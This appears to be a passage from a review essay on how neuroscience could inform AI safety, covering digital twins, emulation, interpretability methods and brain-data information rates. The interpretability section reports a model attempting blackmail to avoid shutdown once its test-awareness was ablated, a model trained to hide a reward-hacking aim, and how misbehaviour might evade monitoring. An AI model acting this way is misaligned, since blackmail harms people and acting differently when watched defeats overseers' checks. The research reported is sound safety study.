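An embodied twin might need less data, because neurons don't all act independently. The number of *dimensions* in their activity is the number of separate patterns needed to describe it. If the activity of 1,000 neurons always rises and falls together, one number describes all of them at any moment, so their activity has one dimension. If they form two groups that vary independently, it has two.

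Noise makes the patterns hard to count. Mineault and colleagues used a method that divides the recorded neurons into two groups, with activity a(t) and b(t). It looks for weights u and v that make the combined signals

u · a(t) and v · b(t)

vary together as closely as possible in one part of the recording. If they also vary together in the rest of it, the pattern counts as a reliable dimension, and the search moves on to the next pattern. Random noise in one neuron doesn't affect the other group, so it adds nothing to the count.

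The count rises with the number of neurons N roughly as a power law:

dimensions ∝ N^α

This is the main reason the mouse range is so wide. Nobody has recorded a whole mouse brain, so researchers have to extrapolate, and small differences in α lead to very large differences in the estimates. Across the datasets, α ranged from 0.5 in a zebrafish study to 0.91 in a mouse study. With 1,000 times as many neurons, the number of dimensions would grow about 32-fold at the lower value and about 540-fold at the higher one.

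Another difference is that the estimate of 10,000 comes from mice behaving spontaneously, while the estimate of 1 million comes from recordings that included mice looking at images. Mineault and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the gap, since varied images can produce many patterns that never appear when a mouse is left to itself.

A low count is therefore encouraging for predicting ordinary activity, but not necessarily for safety. The isolation neurons described earlier stop firing when a mouse is with others, so a twin trained only on mice in company would have little chance to learn about them, even if it predicted everything else well.

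### Would an emulated person be safer?

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulation might be a safer route to human-level AI than the alternatives. Mineault and colleagues describe each reason and give an objection to it.

*Mutual understanding.* People have long experience of predicting other people, and could apply it to an emulation. The objection is that an emulation might think much faster than a person. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at 2 billion cycles a second. This comparison exaggerates the likely difference in speed, because simulating a neuron takes many cycles. Detailed models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons currently need about 500 hours of processor time to simulate one second. But if hardware did allow an emulation to run 1,000 times faster than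 a brain, it could think for a day between two questions asked a minute and a half apart. People might then find it hard to interpret its answers as they would a friend's.

An emulation should care about roughly what the original person cared about, but it would also inherit human aggression and desire for power. A partial copy could be worse than either a person or an ordinary AI system. Current models mostly leave out the chemical signals behind motivation, so researchers might reproduce human reasoning some time before human sympathy.

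Emulation might slow takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It needs so many microscopes and so much money that governments should see it coming. But crude early emulations might help to build better ones, which would speed up progress. Bostrom thought the research would probably lead to *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows loosely from the brain, before anyone completed an emulation. He ranked neuromorphic AI as less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of emulation and neuromorphic AI with that of AI built from scratch.

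Mineault and colleagues reply that emulation needs only to be safer than the alternatives, not perfectly safe. That is fair, but emulation also has to arrive before the alternatives do. AI built without brain data is advancing much faster than human connectomics, so the case for emulation as the first route to human-level AI looks weak. Work on small animals is easier to defend because it can show which biological details matter.

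### Familiar behaviour and new situations

A model can match an animal closely in every recorded situation and still differ from it elsewhere. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks that Simeon and co-workers trained on activity from 284 worms, using the first half of each recording for training and the second half for testing. The best networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. But the test used the same worms in the same conditions, so it couldn't show how well the networks would predict the activity of a worm that met something new.

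The problem is worse for an emulated person, because the emulation itself is a new situation. No human has ever been copied, paused or run at high speed, or has lived without a body. Even a perfect 50-year record of someone's behaviour would contain no examples from those conditions. Reproducing the internal causes of their behaviour should help, but the fly model was wrong about Phantom because of one simplification that made no difference in most of the other tests.

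Mineault and colleagues hope that each extra constraint, whether from neural activity, a body or a connectome, will exclude more unsafe possibilities. This is plausible for clumsy or bizarre behaviour, but less clear for harmful behaviour that is entirely human, because brain data would not exclude it.

Testing is also difficult because small errors grow. Two identical animals in slightly different positions may soon be doing different things, so a good model can fail to predict what an animal will do an hour later. Mineault and colleagues compare this to the difference between weather and climate, since forecasters can say how many storms are likely next year but not which days they will occur.

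Zador and colleagues proposed the *embodied Turing test*, which checks the "climate" of behaviour. A judge watches a virtual animal and a real one in a virtual environment and tries to tell them apart. A virtual beaver passes if it does the kinds of things that beavers do, even if it never matches a particular beaver's exact actions. The test also includes environments the model wasn't trained in, so a model can't pass by replaying familiar behaviour.

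This test is a clear improvement on measuring prediction errors, but a judge may never see the rare situation in which the model goes wrong, and a developer can train a model to satisfy the judge. It also tests only behaviour. The fly experiment suggests that it would be useful to also activate or silence the same neurons in the animal and the model and see whether both change in the same way.

Larval zebrafish would suit a combined test. Researchers could record 20 fish for two hours each as they swam in a virtual stream, then train one digital twin on movement alone and another on movement and brain activity. They would then show each fish an expanding shadow, like an approaching predator, ten times, and repeat this while silencing a chosen group of neurons. Neither the shadow nor the silencing would appear in the training data. With 200 trials of each kind, the researchers could estimate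 the escape rate to within about 7 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if individual fish differed a lot. If the twin trained on brain activity better predicted how silencing changed the escape rate, the brain recordings would have captured something about the causes of that change.

### What human data can contribute

None of these experiments is possible in healthy people, and EEG, fMRI and behaviour provide too little information to build a human model instead. Forty hours of fMRI, with a scan every two seconds and about 160,000 voxels of 2 millimetres, gives about 12 billion numbers. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or more than 8,000 for each of those numbers, and many of the numbers duplicate information in neighbouring ones. EEG has far fewer channels than fMRI has voxels. A diary of a million words, at roughly 10 bits a word, holds about 10 million bits, or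 one bit for every 10 million synapses.

Synapses follow rules, so a model wouldn't need a separate measurement for each one. But researchers would still have to infer those rules from data, and a voxel that averages over 100,000 neurons can't show how any two of them connect. Many different brains would produce the same scans and diary.

Human data can still rule models out. Researchers can calculate the voltages or blood responses that a simulated brain would produce and compare them with real recordings, just as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen simulated voxels. A model that showed the wrong rhythms during sleep, or never made the mistakes that people make, would be wrong in some respect. Simpler models, which describe the average activity of each brain region, can also be fitted to an individual. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that this is much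 easier than fitting a simulation of every neuron. These simpler models could help explain how one person's brain differs from another's, but they contain no individual neurons, and so no record of what that person has learned or come to care about.

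## What neuroscience adds to looking inside AI systems

Nobody can record most of the neurons in a human brain, but researchers who have an AI model's weights can read and alter all of those weights, as well as the model's activations (the values its internal units take while it runs). They can also repeat an input exactly, copy the model and undo any damage. Assurance therefore differs from robustness and specification, because researchers need to understand the AI itself, and a brain recording is at best indirect evidence about it.

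Neuroscience could contribute data about brains, methods for studying them, or theories of how minds work. The data has contributed least. A model can predict brain recordings well without anyone knowing why it gives a particular answer, and Brain-Score's plateau suggests that even comparing models with brains has limits. Methods transfer more easily, and Mineault and colleagues count interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, among the few areas where neuroscience has already helped AI safety.

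### Tuning curves and lesions

To find out what a neuron does, physiologists vary a stimulus and record how the neuron's firing changes, which gives its tuning curve. They may then silence the neuron to see which abilities suffer. Interpretability researchers do much the same with artificial networks. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually study *features*, which are directions in the combined activity of many units, and *circuits*, the connected components that compute with them. If h is the model's activity and v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove the feature with

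h′ = h − (v · h)v

Anything at right angles to v stays as it was. Researchers call this an ablation, and it is the counterpart of a lesion.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used ablation to investigate a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. In the test, the model acts as an email assistant and reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read the emails, its activity contained directions associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional". This suggested that it had recognised a test, but didn't show that the recognition affected its behaviour. The researchers therefore ran the scenario 180 times with those directions ablated, or removed, and 180 times with them intact.

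The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13. Recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour, but far from the only one, since the altered model didn't attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs. A developer who observed only the unaltered model would have missed the problem.

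### Comparing and steering representations

fMRI researchers often compare brains with representational similarity analysis, and *centred kernel alignment* applies similar logic to the layers of a network. If K and L are tables of the similarities between the same items in two layers, after subtracting the averages, then

alignment = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A value of 1 means that both layers arrange the items in the same way, even if they use different units. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions associated with words in each layer of Claude, the layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle stretch and a short final one.

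With an AI model, researchers can also change a representation and see what happens. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word never appears. Suppose that three numbers describe its activity: 3 for "spider", 0.5 for "ant" and 2 for everything else. Swapping the first two changes

(3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2)

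The principle is the same in the real model, but the directions have thousands of dimensions and aren't at right angles, so the researchers first solve for the two amounts. After the swap, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the "spider" direction partly encoded "8", in which case swapping the animals would have replaced the answer directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so the model seems to have identified the animal before it computed the number of legs.

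### Behavioural controls

Animals and infants can't explain their answers, so psychologists have become good at designing experiments that rule out shortcuts to the right answer. Researchers can use the same designs on language models, even ones they can't see inside.

Suppose a story describes a box labelled "biscuits" that contains pencils. Anna reads the label but doesn't open the box, and a model is asked what she thinks is inside. A model that correctly answers "biscuits" may understand that people can hold false beliefs, or it may have learned to repeat the label whenever a story contains a mislabelled box. In a matched story, the box is made of clear glass, so Anna can see the pencils. A model that just repeats the label would get every original story right and every glass-box story wrong. If researchers give credit only when a model gets both stories in a pair right, repeating the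 label scores zero and guessing randomly between the two objects scores 25 per cent on average.

The same kind of control helps with internal measurements. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude identical passages after different questions. When they asked Claude to predict the next word of one passage, it correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear among the strongest internal directions. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared among them at three places in the passage. Only the question had changed, so it must explain the difference.

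### A microprocessor that neuroscience couldn't explain

All these methods can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip. They treated running three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviour. Jonas says in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that people understand this chip at every level, unlike anything in biology.

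Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. Each of these performs a small general operation that the game happens to need, though a physiologist might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though their function was not to represent brightness. Jonas and Kording concluded that many of the methods, "when used naïvely", don't lead to a meaningful understanding.

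"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip and failed to explain how the chip processes information. The data was complete, so poor recordings can't explain the failure. This is a serious warning for AI research, where the data is equally complete. If removing a component makes a model lie, the component might represent honesty, or it might do some routine work that honest answers require.

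The same methods could still work on AI models, even though they failed on the microprocessor. The rules of Donkey Kong are in its software, so there was no reason for any transistor to specialise in the game. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, and some of its components may well specialise. Researchers can also run stronger tests than removing one part at a time. In the spider swap, for instance, they predicted a particular new answer, while a lesion usually lets them predict only that something will go wrong.

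Engineers can describe a chip module by module, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has that kind of hierarchy, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* AI models are in between, because engineers designed the layers but training determined how the work is divided among them.

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. AI researchers can create such systems by deliberately training a model to have a flaw. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models (systems that score answers during training) and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its internal activity even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. This is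 encouraging, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which words to count, as these researchers did.

### A theory of consciousness tested on Claude

The method that found those words came out of a test of *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts it to all these processes. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The theory is about how information is used, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experiences.

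They started from the idea that people can put conscious thoughts into words, and looked for the parts of Claude's activity that make it ready to produce particular words. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

J_ℓ measures how a small change in the layer's activity affects the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives one direction for each *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Averaging favours words that the model could use in many contexts over the word it is about to produce in a particular context. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. They use the term *J-space* for the activity that a few of these directions can describe, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

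They then tested whether the J-space had other properties of a workspace.

| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Claude thinks of a sport, and researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | Claude names rugby |
| Deliberate control | Claude works out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the J-space |
| Broadcast | Researchers make the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | The answer fits the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
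| Selectivity | Researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" while Claude works on a Spanish passage | Claude says the passage is in French, but continues it in fluent Spanish |

The evidence on report is strong. When the researchers split each concept's representation into two parts, the part inside the J-space held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping that part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside it. The evidence on broadcast is weaker, because swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words. This may be because Claude handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens doesn't find them.

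Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in the text had little effect on the model's ability to judge sentiment or answer multiple-choice questions, but the heaviest form of removal reduced its accuracy on two-step reasoning almost to zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results internally.

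### Disputes about the workspace

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. One concerns *ignition*. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, brain activity either surges into a widespread, lasting state or dies away, with little in between. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that nobody had shown this in Claude.

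Anthropic's team then added an experiment in which they blended the input codes of two countries, A and B:

e = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

In early layers, the model's activity followed the blend smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity switched sharply from one country to the other as α increased. This resembles ignition. But the activity as a whole switched almost as sharply as the J-space did, so the result is weak evidence that the J-space in particular works like the brain's workspace.

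Capacity is also hard to compare. People can hold three or four items in working memory. About 25 J-space directions are active at once, but many of them are aspects of the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any moment. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity. Claude has no such loops within a single pass through its layers, although it can reread what it has written.

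Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, make a more basic objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are less convinced that these form one unified stream. They also note that the paper doesn't show the separate modules that the original theory describes. The lens selects directions for their influence on future words, so these directions could have wide effects for unrelated reasons, without any shared mechanism.

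This matters for assurance because monitoring a single workspace would be much easier than monitoring many separate processes. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space. A plan could also escape notice if no single token names it.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another. These early independent checks are especially useful because the original researchers studied their own company's models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

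### Is complete access enough?

The Jacobian lens used a model and 1,000 texts, with no brain data. An older tool, the logit lens, reads words from a model's layers more directly, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same structure. Engineers with no interest in brains might well have found the J-space eventually. This supports the view that complete access to a model makes brain recordings unnecessary for assurance.

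Theories of the mind can guide research on AI systems. Dehaene and Naccache say that workspace theory gave the researchers more concrete guidance than its rivals could have. They helped develop the theory, so they are not neutral, but some of the experiments support their claim. One was based on a test in which people have to avoid an obvious response. Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from early J-space layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. An auditor could use that difference to look for the parts of a model that suppress an unwanted response.

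Another test adapts research on conditioning. People and animals can learn to link two overlapping stimuli without awareness, but they seem to need awareness if a second or two separates the stimuli. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of distracting words between them varies. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs the link across longer gaps but not between adjacent words. The brain and behavioural data contribute indirectly, by giving a reason to run the test.

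Theories can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as whatever doesn't need the J-space. With that definition, no experiment could contradict the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. To test the claim, researchers would have to classify tasks as automatic or not before running the ablation.

Another use of theory is to design models that are easier to inspect. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* proposes separating the networks that predict the world from those that choose actions, partly to improve interpretability. No one knows whether this would help in practice, and it would not make existing models easier to interpret.

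### A blind test on models with known flaws

A fair test of what workspace theory adds wouldn't need new brain recordings. Researchers could train 100 small open models to have various hidden flaws, and 100 similar models without them. They would stop training half of the flawed models soon after the flaw appeared, and continue training the rest until the behaviour was routine. Auditors who didn't know which models were flawed, or what the flaws were, would examine each one on ordinary prompts using the Jacobian lens, the logit lens or behavioural tests alone.

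With 100 flawed models, the researchers could estimate each method's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, and they could use the 100 sound models to measure how often it raised false alarms. Workspace theory also suggests that the Jacobian lens should miss more of the routine flaws than of the others. With 50 models in each half, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 28 percentage points. If the difference appeared, auditors would know that a clean reading from the lens is weak evidence that a model's most practised habits are sound.

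## When brain recordings are worth more than behaviour

An hour in an MRI scanner costs about as much as 44 hours of answers from online participants. Mineault and colleagues accept that anyone planning to collect brain data on a large scale first needs a use for which it is more useful than behavioural data. They say this could be the case if people's behaviour can't provide the information, or if brain recordings provide more information per dollar.

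### Information that behaviour can't provide

Mineault and colleagues suggest several cases where brain recordings may be worth more than behaviour. Moral judgements and complex emotions are hard to label. Drivers avoid accidents without being able to explain how. Identifying intent, malice or flattery depends on whether someone's state of mind matches their behaviour, which behaviour alone can't show.

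The driving example is weaker than it looks, because behaviour includes more than what drivers say. A simulator can record where drivers look and when they lift a foot off the accelerator, and researchers can remove a parked van to see whether drivers still slow down. These measurements and tests could reveal what drivers rely on even if they don't know it.

Hidden states are a better reason to use brain recordings, but decoders for them are hard to calibrate. To train a decoder to recognise insincere praise, researchers need brain recordings of praise they already know is insincere. They might ask people to rate an essay privately and then discuss it with its author. But comparing the private rating with the public praise reveals the insincerity without a scanner. The scanner helps only if the decoder also works when nobody gives a private rating. The evidence on this is discouraging, since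 the classifiers described earlier could not decode people's intentions in a new context.

Recordings also depend on cooperation, because people can stop a decoder from following a story by thinking about something else (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*).

Donoso's proposal depends on brain recordings adding something that existing text doesn't provide. Donoso argues that a decoder with unlimited recordings could in principle reconstruct any text that people have ever written, but that this would be pointless because the text already exists. Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that fine-tuning on brain data had helped in a way directly relevant to safety.

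### Counting bits

Comparing value for money requires a measure of information. Researchers who build brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into text, speech or movement, use the *information transfer rate*. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If an interface chooses among N options and is right with probability P, the standard formula for the information in each choice is

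B = log₂ N + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

The first term is the information a perfect interface would convey, and the other two subtract what is lost to errors. Multiplying B by the number of choices per second gives the rate.

In 2023, Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a participant with implanted electrodes. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, lists a speed of 62 words a minute and an error rate of 23.8 per cent with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. With N = 125,000 and P = 0.762,

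B = 16.93 − 0.30 − 4.52 ≈ 12.1 bits per word

12.1 × 62/60 ≈ 12.5 bits per second

Mineault and colleagues list 13.33 bits per second for the same interface. They don't show their working, but multiplying the number of correct words per second by 16.93 bits per word gives exactly that figure. This simpler method doesn't subtract anything for the confusion that wrong words cause.

Both figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that every word is equally likely, and English is much more predictable than that. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, which implies 5 or 6 bits per word. On that basis, even a perfect decoder would convey only about 5 or 6 bits a second at this speed.

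The decoder also uses a language model to turn uncertain signals into plausible sentences. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that the language model's predictions can dominate the neural evidence when an interface decodes words or meanings. Some of the information in a fluent sentence may therefore come from the statistics of English rather than the person's brain.

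### Bits per dollar

The table combines the roadmap's rates with the hourly prices given earlier. It also includes the odd-one-out task, in which volunteers for Muttenthaler and colleagues made 330 judgements in about 45 minutes. Each judgement is a choice among three pictures, so it conveys at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

| Source | Bits per second | Price per hour | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
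| Speech | 39 | $16 | 8,800 |
| Overt behaviour, at its estimated limit | 10 | $16 | 2,250 |
| Odd-one-out judgements | At most 0.19 | $16 | At most 44 |
| Implanted electrodes | 6.6–13.3 | No standard price | – |
| fMRI | 3.2–7.0 | $700 | 17–36 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.3 | $20–260 | 18–240 |
| EEG, flickering targets | 16.9 | $20–260 | 230–3,000 |

The two figures at the top conflict because speech is overt behaviour. The 39-bit estimate measures how predictable a syllable is from the one before it, so it misses most of what a listener could predict from the rest of the conversation. Zheng and Meister's lower estimate is the fairer benchmark for meaning.

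By that benchmark, fMRI is an expensive way to get information. At 7 bits a second, an hour of scanning would have to cost no more than $11 to match behaviour, and even the Czech laboratory's $200 is 18 times that. An implant that conveyed 13.3 bits a second would have to cost no more than $21 an hour, including a share of the cost of surgery.

EEG with flickering targets seems competitive at the lowest price. Each letter on a screen flickers at its own frequency, and the visual cortex follows the flicker of whichever letter the person is looking at. The method transmits information quickly because the signal mostly reveals where someone is looking, which a cheap eye tracker can also measure. Mineault and colleagues rightly consider this method less relevant to fine-tuning AI models.

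In the odd-one-out task, people choose among three pictures. Developers already use these judgements to train vision models, but the judgements provide at most 44 bits per dollar, not much more than fMRI, because people doing the task convey far less than their limit of 10 bits a second. The general benchmark therefore exaggerates the advantage of the behavioural data that developers actually collect, although all of this information is about the question the researchers wanted to answer.

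### What the fMRI figure measures

The higher fMRI rate apparently comes from Antonello and colleagues. They scanned three people who listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, then tested whether a model could tell which passage of a new story matched each two-second scan. The model ranked the true passage against more than 140,000 others. If the true passage came ninth, for instance, the scan provided

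log₂(140,000 / 9) ≈ 13.9 bits

For one participant, the average was 13.9 bits per scan, or 6.95 bits a second. The model ranked the true passage first for more than 30 per cent of the scans. The list of alternatives was too short to show how much further those scans could have narrowed the choice, so the researchers extrapolated and describe the result as a lower bound. They estimate that a perfect model of the brain's responses would add at least 2.7 bits per scan.

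A decoder can pick the right passage from a list much more easily than it can write the passage out. When a speaker described having no shoes and no wallet, the decoder for one listener produced a passage about having no savings. Decoding 15 minutes of scanning took 500 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Even at $1 an hour, decoding an hour of fMRI would cost $2,000, more than the scan itself.

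### Newer results

Implanted electrodes have improved since the roadmap. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* describes results published in March 2026. A man with a spinal cord injury typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute by attempting to move his fingers, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. If each keystroke were a perfect choice among 30 equally likely keys, his rate would be about 9 bits a second, which is still within the roadmap's range.

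Another recent implant turns attempted speech directly into a synthetic voice. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that listeners correctly matched 94 per cent of the implant's sentences to one of six options. When they had to write down what they heard, the median word error rate was 44 per cent. By the standard formula, the six-option test gives only 2.1 bits per sentence, however long the sentence is, because a choice among six can convey at most 2.6 bits.

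The highest information rate comes from sheep. *SONIC*, a 2025 preprint, describes playing them rapid sequences of tones and decoding the tones from electrodes in the auditory cortex at over 200 bits a second. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, compare this with estimates of about 10 bits a second for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for electrodes inside blood vessels. The comparison may underrate rival devices, since Mineault and colleagues cite a preprint in which a dense surface array was used to decode visual stimuli at 45 bits a second, though not in people.

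Paradromics, which makes the sheep implant, cautions that this performance won't necessarily carry over to other uses. The US regulator has allowed the company to run a speech trial in people, according to pharmaphorum's *Neuralink rival Paradromics cleared to start speech trial*. Until there are results from that trial, the figure of 200 bits a second measures only how well the device picks up what a sheep hears.

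Raw data rates are even less informative. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists an implant with 65,536 sites that transmits about 100 million bits a second. It appears to be the same design as the surface array whose recordings were decoded at 45 bits a second. If so, it transmitted about two million raw bits for every decoded bit.

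All these advances require surgery, so they don't change the comparison for methods that healthy volunteers can use. Mineault and colleagues also have hopes for functional ultrasound, which has reached only 0.087 bits a second but, they point out, could image a volume thousands of times larger. Reaching 10 bits a second would require a 115-fold improvement, which is possible only if the extra tissue provides mostly new information.

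### Messages are not reasons

The information transfer rate measures how well a decoder recovers a message that someone meant to send or a stimulus that the researchers chose. This is its main weakness for process supervision, because a developer who wants to train a model on human reasoning needs to know how people reached their decisions.

Let R be the recording, Z the process behind a decision, X the situation, and A everything the person said and did. What the developer needs is

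I(Z; R | X, A),

the information that the recording adds about the process once the situation and the behaviour are known. For a perfect spelling interface, this could be zero, because the user could have typed the same sentence. The tones in the sheep experiment were also part of X, so recovering them told the researchers nothing new about the situation.

A recording can also be useful when it provides little information. Suppose a scan could show whether someone returned a lost wallet out of honesty or because of the camera above the counter. If the two motives were equally common, the scan would provide one bit. At one decision a minute, that is 0.017 bits a second, which is lower than the rate of any interface in the roadmap's survey. Yet that bit might be exactly what the developer needed.

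Zheng and Meister's work suggests that brain recordings could contain a lot of information that behaviour doesn't reveal. As Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* summarises it, human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while behaviour puts out about 10. But the brain discards most of that billion, and recording the discarded bits would not help explain a decision.

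Researchers can't observe Z directly, so they can't calculate I(Z; R | X, A) for most decisions that matter. A more practical measure would be how many hours of behavioural data an hour of brain recording can replace. To estimate this, researchers could train one model on both kinds of data and another on behaviour alone, then find out how many extra hours of behaviour the second model needs to do equally well on new problems. At current prices, an hour of fMRI would have to replace about 44 hours of behaviour to be worth its cost. If the second model never caught up, however much behavioural data it had, that would be good evidence that the recordings contained information that behaviour lacks.

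### Combining animals, scans and behaviour

A project can use more than one kind of data. Mineault and colleagues see promise in combining digital twins built from animal recordings, which capture finer detail, with fine-tuning on human brain data.

One version would start with a network trained to predict neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. Researchers would then adapt its weights W to human fMRI, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights:

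loss = error on human fMRI + λ · ‖W − W_macaque‖²

λ is difficult to choose. If it is too high, the network's responses stay too much like a monkey's, and if it is too low, training may destroy the fine detail learned from the monkey recordings. The fMRI error won't show this loss because each voxel averages over so many neurons, so researchers would need to test the adapted network on faintly altered pictures. They would also need to compare it with an ordinary image network adapted to the same scans, to tell whether the monkey recordings had helped.

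Another design would collect behaviour from many people and brain recordings from a few. For example, 5,000 people could each spend an hour making moral decisions online, for about $80,000 in total, and 12 people could each do ten hours of the same task in a scanner, for $84,000. Researchers could learn from the 12 how response times and eye movements relate to brain activity, then use those measures to estimate brain activity in the other 5,000.

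Those estimates can't reveal anything about a person that wasn't already in that person's behaviour. If Ẑ is calculated from A alone, then

I(Z; Ẑ) ≤ I(Z; A)

The scans can still show which parts of the behaviour deserve attention. For example, they might show that a pause before answering usually means doubt in one kind of dilemma and boredom in another. Knowing this would make the 5,000 people's data more useful, but it wouldn't reveal a motive that left no trace in their behaviour.

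Donoso would use brain data for only a few training steps. Developers could choose those steps by looking for decisions where two explanations predict the same behaviour but different brain activity. When people share money, for instance, researchers might scan them only in trials where fairness and fear of criticism would both lead to an equal split.

Mineault and colleagues also suggest training a language model to generate "hidden brain tokens", predicted fragments of brain activity, before each piece of text, much as current models write out their reasoning before answering. This is attractive in practice because the model would need recordings only during training. But if the model could predict the tokens perfectly from text, the recordings would have added only a useful way of organising information already in the text.

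Mineault and colleagues recommend recording each person for at least ten hours during games that involve cooperation, ethics and working out what others think. Their examples include Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and can betray one another, and Hanabi, in which they must cooperate using limited hints. Games produce a lot of behaviour alongside the recordings, so they would suit a test of the exchange rate. The researchers knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on brain data from games.

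### Is there enough time?

Neuroscience may be too slow to help. The number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years, and *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) cites an older estimate of 7.4 years. AI is advancing much faster by one common measure, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, uses results from METR, a research non-profit, and reports that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that continued, it would grow about 30,000-fold in the time the number of recorded neurons takes to double.

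The two rates aren't directly comparable. Task length measures performance. AISI estimates, for example, that under its test conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The number of recorded neurons is an input to research, and doubling it doesn't make a model of the brain twice as good. Researchers can also get more data by recording for longer or in more animals.

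Training compute is a closer equivalent because it is also an input. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. That is still about 12 times the doubling rate for electrodes and nearly four times the rate for imaging.

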